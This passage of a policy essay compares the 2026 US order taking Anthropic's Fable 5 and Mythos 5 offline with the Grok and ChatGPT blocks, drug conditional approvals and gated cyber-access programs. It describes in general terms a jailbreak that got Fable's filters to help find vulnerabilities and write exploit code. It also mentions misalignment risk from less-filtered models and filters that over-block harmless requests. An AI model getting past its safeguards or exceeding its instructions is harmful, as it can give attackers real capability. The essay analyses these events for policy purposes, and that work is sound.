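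Governments tightened the limits partly because the science improved and partly because CFCs became easier to replace. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would phase out CFCs, and substitutes soon became cheaper and more widely available. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change, and they had an extra ten years to make it. In terms of the balance-of-harms rule, the probability of the danger rose while the cost of acting fell. The schedule gave governments a regular occasion to take both into account.

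A small first cut can allow damage that takes decades to reverse. CFCs can remain in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so those released during the early negotiations are still destroying ozone. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until about the 2060s. Stricter limits in 1987 would have prevented some of this damage, but fewer governments might have signed.

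### What carries over to AI

A chemical stays the same after a regulator approves it. The thyroid study of DCPA was years late, but it still described the product that farmers were using. An equally late study of a frontier model would probably describe a model that had already been replaced. Developers also update their models, and users may connect them to new tools or find jailbreaks, so a model that passed a test in January may be able to do more in June. An AI regulator would therefore need much shorter deadlines than those for pesticides. It would also need to make the developer responsible for supplying evidence on all its models, so that the developer could not escape this duty by releasing a successor.

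Toxicity tests are also more standardized than tests of AI. Laboratories give groups of rats different doses and record the highest one that causes no harm. For DCPA, the EPA then applied a tenfold safety margin for differences between rats and people and another for differences among people. There is no agreed equivalent margin between a model's score on a virology test and the help it would give a real attacker. The neonicotinoid dispute is closer to the AI case because the regulator and the manufacturer disagreed about the test itself. Governments could also limit CFCs by the tonne under the Montreal Protocol, but there is no such unit for dangerous capability.

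An AI model can be easier or harder to recall than a pesticide, depending on how the developer releases it. AMVAC had to organize a program to collect DCPA from shops and farms. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop the service for everyone at once. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can collect all the copies. Publishing weights is more like putting CFCs into the atmosphere, so a regulator has to impose any restriction before the release.

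The production cap in some section 5(e) orders would work well for models that developers host themselves. A regulator could let a developer serve only a limited number of users until it delivered the results of a specified test. The permission should lapse automatically if the results are late, since the EPA missed overdue studies for years when it relied on its staff to notice them.

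## Government orders that take an AI system offline

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone after the US government ordered it to keep them away from foreigners. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy because of an order about personal data. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualized fake images. All four restrictions ended within about a month. Outsiders could tell why a government had acted, and what would satisfy it, more easily in some cases than in others.

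### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organizations in its Project Glasswing program, which look for software flaws in order to fix them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

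Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, Fortune (2026) reported. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

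The two sides' accounts of Friday differ but are mostly compatible. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, later said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic had only a few hours to act voluntarily, and it may not have had enough evidence to judge the request.

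Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

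Peter Swire, an expert on technology law, told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Sacks's account supports this, since a government that wants a model fixed or withdrawn is not mainly concerned with its users' nationality. Those who lost access included the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, and hospitals in the United Kingdom, according to a British member of parliament.

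### What the jailbreak showed

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of that concern. Sacks publicly linked it to the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

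Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is much less alarming. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it concluded that the jailbreak had got only requests of this kind past the filters.

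If that is right, taking Fable offline prevented almost none of the harm the researchers had demonstrated, because an attacker could get the same help from a model that stayed on the market. But Anthropic's tests covered only what the researchers obtained, and the government could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker might obtain with a similar method. A minor weakness in a very capable model's safeguards may also deserve more attention than a serious one in a weaker model's. An administration official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because none had reached Mythos's level.

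According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

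Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Yet if Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. They may have reached that view only after the order, in which case the department acted before its testers had finished.

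The case for including Mythos 5 in the order was even weaker. Its users were vetted organizations that already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable's filters gave them little new.

### Critics and defenders of the order

Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and called the government's response "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending computer systems ask every day. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organized the letter, said the government had set a precedent against American models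 doing defensive research.

The best argument for the order is that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the conservative course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. An export lawyer made this argument in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had brought the order on itself and accused the company of not taking the matter seriously.

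This is a good reason to act on a Friday evening while the facts are unclear, but it weakens each day afterwards, because checking whether other models could do the same things did not take long. Anthropic had already reported on June 12 that other public models could find the vulnerabilities. By the logic of the balance-of-harms rule, this finding should have lowered the estimate of the harm the order was preventing, and the government should then have narrowed the order or explained why the finding did not matter.

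In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw a partial benefit in the action. He noted that it went far beyond what most safety advocates had dared to propose, so nobody could now say that a government would never do such a thing. He also warned that a government without a good procedure ready may act haphazardly and destructively.

### How the order ended

On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria the department would use to lift the order. They wanted answers by June 26.

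On June 26 Lutnick let around 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards, which is understandable because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. But the government already knew who many of these users were on June 12, and could have exempted them then.

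Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and when it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the classifier adds little protection while interrupting programmers more often.

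According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for joint research. It said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

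The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is not neutral, because its lawyers represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order on June 23. But the criticism is accurate, and Anthropic's other customers have the same problem, since they cannot see the detailed terms on which their access depends.

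Lutnick said in September that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This explains the end of the restriction more by the company's cooperation than by how dangerous the model was.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department uses this second power by private letter, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that the department also doesn't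 need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

The regulation covers specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

It is also unclear whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. The model's weights are the technology itself, and an ordinary user never sees them. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

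The government could reply that access may eventually give away the technology, because foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the same rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. The government could also reply that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this made the order's legal basis at least plausible. But the letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, covered the models as a whole and not any category of answers.

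No court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. A short order can easily escape review this way, which leaves the government free to use the same power again. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process that President Trump set up on June 2. Trump's order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Fable directive amounted to the compulsory system Trump had ruled out, with less process than the voluntary one.

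Anthropic does not object to the government having this power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections would have helped both sides, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, but without published criteria he could not easily prove it.

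### The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Anyone could see the harm in the Grok case, whereas the harm in the Fable case was a prediction. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, asked Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, demanding effective technical and moderation safeguards. The companies replied on January 7 and 9. The regulator found that they relied mainly on users to report abuse, which did not address how the tool worked. A report can get a fake picture removed, but only after other people have seen it and perhaps copied it.

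Indonesia's communications ministry publicly warned on January 7 that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against making pornographic images from photographs of Indonesians, and said it might cut off access. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and summoned X's representatives. Malaysia blocked it on January 11 and said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place.

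X announced on January 14 that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing when editing photographs on the network, including for subscribers. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after its regulator met the company and concluded that X had added the required safeguards. The regulator said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia restored access conditionally on February 1, after X sent a letter setting out the steps it had taken. The ministry said it would test those measures itself and block Grok again if it found further violations.

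Malaysia's procedure was better than the American one because it warned the companies and gave them two chances to fix the problem. It also considered their replies and explained why the replies were inadequate. The exchange took eight days, so giving notice caused little delay. However, the case involved little scientific dispute. Nobody seriously doubted that the images existed or that they hurt people, and the disagreement was about how much a company had to do to prevent them.

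Both governments stopped people from using the whole chatbot, including for purposes unrelated to images. A telecoms regulator can tell internet providers to block a website, but it can't remove one feature from it. People in both countries could still reach Grok through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and X itself remained available. The blocks probably did more to pressure the company than to stop determined users from making images.

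### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A fault ten days earlier had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not tell people it was collecting their data, gave out inaccurate information about them, and did not check users' ages.

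The order took effect immediately and gave OpenAI 20 days to report its response. It concerned data processing and did not require OpenAI to close the service, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy starting March 31. As with Fable, the company could comply only by doing more than the order explicitly required.

What the Garante did next distinguishes this case from the others. On April 11, after meeting OpenAI, it adopted a list of conditions and published it the following day:

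- OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, including to people who did not use ChatGPT.
- It had to base its training on consent or legitimate interest, two of the legal grounds in EU privacy law, and not on the performance of a contract.
- People had to be able to object to the use of their data, and to have false information corrected or, if that was impossible, deleted.
- OpenAI had to ask users their age when the service returned, submit a plan for a proper age-checking system by the end of May, and introduce the system by the end of September.
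- It had to run a public information campaign.

OpenAI had until April 30 to meet most of the required measures. It added a notice, an objection form and an age question, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The measures that would take longer did not delay its return, so ChatGPT operated under conditional permission for the last few months of the process.

The list was easy to satisfy partly because it consisted mostly of procedures. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete them. ChatGPT continued to produce false statements. A regulator who needs a clear condition for lifting an order may be tempted to choose one that the company can meet quickly, whether or not it fixes the original problem. The EPA set a condition of this kind when it first suspended DCPA.

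The investigation continued after the block, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to notify it of the March 2023 leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. An interim order needs less proof than a fine, so the annulment doesn't by itself show that the 2023 order was a mistake. But the ruling came almost three years after the block, too late to affect it.

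### What happened to Italian programmers

The Italian order is useful to researchers because it was sudden and applied to only one country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within weeks. They used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared how it changed in Italy and in other European countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If programmers everywhere slow down before Easter, for example, the comparison removes that effect.

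Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. To find out why, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, built by combining other countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the ban, and found a clear rise in the use of tools for getting around blocks. Their explanation is that people spent the first days finding a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on working.

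Newer evidence has weakened the 50% figure. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been losing time to faulty suggestions that an expert would have recognized at once. These findings concern the models of early 2023, however. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a similar block today could do far more damage.

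A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, using a sample limited to a short period around it. The fall was probably larger for programmers who lost access, because the Italian group also includes those who got around the block. If half the group had done so without losing any time, for instance, the effect on the rest would have been about twice as large.

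Circumvention made the ban less disruptive but also less protective. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still giving OpenAI personal data, and OpenAI could no longer easily tell that the data came from Italy. Someone who evaluates a ban only by how much disruption it causes could mistake widespread evasion for good design. The Fable order did not have this weakness, because Anthropic switched off the model itself and a VPN could not restore access. The order was therefore more effective than the other measures, but also more disruptive for people who had done nothing wrong.

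### The four restrictions compared

| Part | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Grok | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a jailbreak | Sexualized images of real people, and safeguards that officials found inadequate | A data leak and apparent breaches of privacy law |
| Standard of evidence | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence; the evaluation was not public | Harm already visible to the public | Apparent breaches, before a full investigation |
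| Scope | All foreigners by order, and everyone in practice | The whole chatbot, in one country | Personal data of people in Italy by order, and all use in Italy in practice |
| Duration | "Until further notice"; 18 days | No end date; 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia | No end date; four weeks |
| Duty to gather evidence | None announced, though Anthropic and CAISI ran tests | X had to show what it had changed, and Indonesia promised its own tests | OpenAI had to report within 20 days, and the Garante kept investigating |
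| Exit condition | None announced in advance | "Effective" safeguards, without a measure of effectiveness | A published list with deadlines |

Malaysia handled notice best. The American and Italian authorities may each have believed they couldn't wait a week, and sometimes a regulator can't. Anthropic met with officials over the following weekend but did not get a formal hearing like the one a pesticide maker can demand after an emergency suspension.

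Each of these governments defined a group of people or a type of data to restrict, but the company or internet provider had to cut off far more. A regulator can reduce this problem by first asking what the company can separate. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but its filters could already sort requests by subject. The government could have asked it to send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model for two weeks while testers examined the jailbreak. This would have hindered defenders somewhat, but people using Fable to write letters or analyze accounts could have continued. It is not public whether officials proposed anything like this during their hours of calls.

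The Italian and Malaysian authorities published their reasons when they acted, but Lutnick's letter was secret until Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Publishing the legal basis, the standard of proof and the test for lifting the order would not have helped attackers, though there is a fair argument for withholding the details of a jailbreak, which would. Silence on those three points also did harm. Officials in Europe took the episode as evidence that Washington could cut them off at any time, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such a changeable approach confused markets and did not improve security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government.

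Italy set the clearest condition for lifting its order, although the Garante took 12 days to produce it. A condition for jailbreaks is harder to write because no company can promise that its model has none, as Anthropic had said when it released Fable. A workable condition would have had to allow some failures. For example, Commerce could have announced that it would lift the order once CAISI confirmed that a new filter stopped the reported technique in 99% of attempts, and that testers had not, in a fixed period, used the technique to make the model do anything that models already on sale could not. Anthropic reports that it has met the first condition, and it might have met the second on the day the order arrived.

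## Permission on conditions while evidence is gathered

The orders against Fable 5, Grok and ChatGPT took products away from people who were already using them. Conditional permission instead lets some people use a product early and relaxes the limits as evidence arrives. Drug regulators have done this for decades, long enough for researchers to count how often the promised evidence arrived.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the emergency use authorization

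The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only on substantial evidence that it works. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization on much less evidence once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies doing so. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The authorization lasts until the secretary ends the declaration, but the FDA can revoke it earlier if the product stops meeting these criteria, without having to prove that the product is harmful.

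On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence came from laboratory tests on cells and reports about small numbers of patients. The authorization covered only drugs from the national stockpile, and only patients who could not join a clinical trial. Limiting it to those patients was sensible, because people who can already get a drug have little reason to enter a trial that might not give it to them.

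On June 5, researchers running RECOVERY, a large randomized trial in British hospitals, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given the drug had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 given usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after granting it. It also cited serious heart problems and doubts that the doses could affect the virus.

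The permission ended quickly, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The decisive evidence came from a trial that others were already running in another country. American hospitals had to report serious side effects, but such reports can't show whether a drug saves lives. A government agency held the authorization and asked for its revocation, so no company was trying to protect its sales. Even so, the revocation did not stop doctors from prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, because the drug was already on sale for malaria, lupus and arthritis.

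### Early approval for drugs that may work

Most conditional permissions for drugs go to companies that have a market to defend. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for serious diseases. A company shows that its drug affects a surrogate measure, such as tumor size on a scan. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes the FDA's standard that a surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients actually benefit. The EU has had a similar permission, the conditional marketing authorization, since 2006.

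| | US emergency use authorization | US accelerated approval | EU conditional marketing authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed at the start | Reason to believe the product may work | An effect on a surrogate | Benefits that outweigh risks, on incomplete data |
| Evidence owed afterwards | Whatever the FDA requires in its letter | A confirmatory trial | The studies listed in the authorization |
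| Duration | Until the emergency declaration ends | No end date | One year, renewable |
| Early end | The FDA revokes it | The FDA withdraws it, and the company can contest this | The European Commission suspends or revokes it |

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) is the most cited count of what happened next. It covers 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use, more than five years after they were granted. In 20 cases (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or better. In 19 it had not, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without that proof.

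This happened because the FDA often accepted another surrogate the second time. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found between 2013 and 2023, only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on how long patients went before their disease got worse, and one was granted despite a negative trial. A company can therefore meet a condition without answering the question that justified it.

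The program is designed to accept some failures, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong to let these drugs in early. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who received drugs during the early-access period for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that they gained a total of 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. But three uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, and about 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

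If nobody could have picked out those three in advance, the figures are a fair argument for letting many drugs in early, and an equally good one for removing the failures quickly.

### Why conditions slip, and what helps

A drug that doesn't work is hard to withdraw once patients believe in it and a company earns money from it. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but its maker contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. Conditional pesticide registrations failed less visibly when the EPA lost track of overdue studies.

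Deadlines alone don't solve this, because drug companies have missed them. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the change also lets the agency withdraw approvals more quickly.

Good evidence supports starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted from accelerated to full. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. The gap was about the same when they added 30 withdrawn approvals.

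The early start may not explain all of that gap. A company confident in its drug may begin the trial sooner and also run it better. Tibau and colleagues also left out 34 approvals that had no outcome yet, which probably include some of the slowest. Still, starting early should help, because a trial that has already enrolled its patients can't lose them when the drug goes on sale.

Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that turned out to extend life were converted faster, in a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for the rest. A delay is therefore a weak sign that a drug is disappointing, which gives a regulator some reason to tighten a permission as the evidence becomes overdue.

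The European design adds automatic expiry. An authorization lapses after a year unless the company applies to renew it, so the burden of acting falls on the company. But officials can keep renewing it. The European Medicines Agency reported that of 30 conditional authorizations granted in the first ten years, 11 had become standard, two had been withdrawn for commercial reasons, and none had been revoked. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease that affects young boys, received a conditional authorization in 2014. The agency's experts recommended against renewal in 2023, after a further trial failed to confirm that the drug worked. The European Commission sent the question back to them and did not finally refuse renewal until March 2025, so the drug stayed authorized for more than ten years.

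It would be hard to call that simple negligence, since families with no other treatment pleaded for the drug.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a limited number of real customers, for a limited time, while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it than comparable firms outside it. This shows that investors liked the sandbox, but not that customers were safer. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. Companies that follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith are protected from administrative fines, but can still face claims for damage. At the end, they receive a report on what the supervisor learned. These reports would be more useful to other regulators if they also recorded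 which products failed.

### Project Glasswing

AI companies have also set their own conditions on access to models, mostly because of hacking risks. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided not to sell the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

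Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when the company added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries. 三村's *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (2026) puts the number of verified flaws of all kinds at more than 129,000 by October. But a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

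On October 6 Anthropic folded Glasswing into a program with three levels of access, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the terms.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
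| Red Team | Authorized test attacks and writing code that exploits flaws | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Glasswing's members move to the Specialized level. Applicants at every level must prove their identity and meet security rules, and Anthropic generally keeps records of their use to look for abuse. Some uses, such as extortion, are forbidden at every level. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

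### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company has sought to admit more people and check them individually. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

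In August OpenAI split access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outside filters from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red adds a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced attack requests. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% without, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, so almost all of the added danger comes with Red access.

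Under OpenAI's contract for organizations, customers may use the models only for authorized defensive work and may not share access. OpenAI can cut them off without a refund. From September 1, individual users also had to log in with a hardware security key. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small number of approved customers in November.

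Checking that users are trustworthy gives little protection against a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards can cause harm through misalignment (the model pursuing something its user did not intend) as well as misuse, and it advises customers to run these models away from the open internet.

### What opens the next stage

A confirmatory drug trial is supposed to answer the question that early approval left open, but Glasswing mostly answered a different one. Its partners, such as banks and software companies, showed how useful Mythos was to defenders by fixing their own code. The safety of releasing such a model to the public depended on whether filters would stop attackers, and the partners' work could not reveal much about that.

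Anthropic planned to get that evidence by first trying new safeguards on a less dangerous model. However, its condition for general release was vague. On June 2 it wrote that such a release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with new safeguards, to everyone.

The two positions are compatible. In June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise. Anthropic had also doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. But nobody outside the company could have used the June 2 statement to judge whether Fable was ready. A better condition would have named a test, such as how many hours outside experts must spend attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had figures of this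 kind but published them as a description of what it had done.

OpenAI's record is mixed too. It tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and judged it below the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy, but put off publishing the full evaluation until after customers had the model. Around the same time, it delayed another model, Astra, because tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

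Both companies can enforce conditions on their customers much better than anyone can enforce conditions on them. If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The EPA's product managers, who worked from handwritten notes, had no comparable mechanism. But if Anthropic published its evidence late, nothing would be shut off automatically. The US government's early access to new models, which Nextgov reports can last up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, is voluntary.

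Gates also keep tools from defenders who need them. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organizations had Mythos or were about to get it. Everyone else had to defend their systems with weaker models or with ones that often refused to help. This is an argument for simple, quick checks at the lower levels, as with the two-day target for Defense access, and for saving long reviews for the few users who want the most dangerous abilities.

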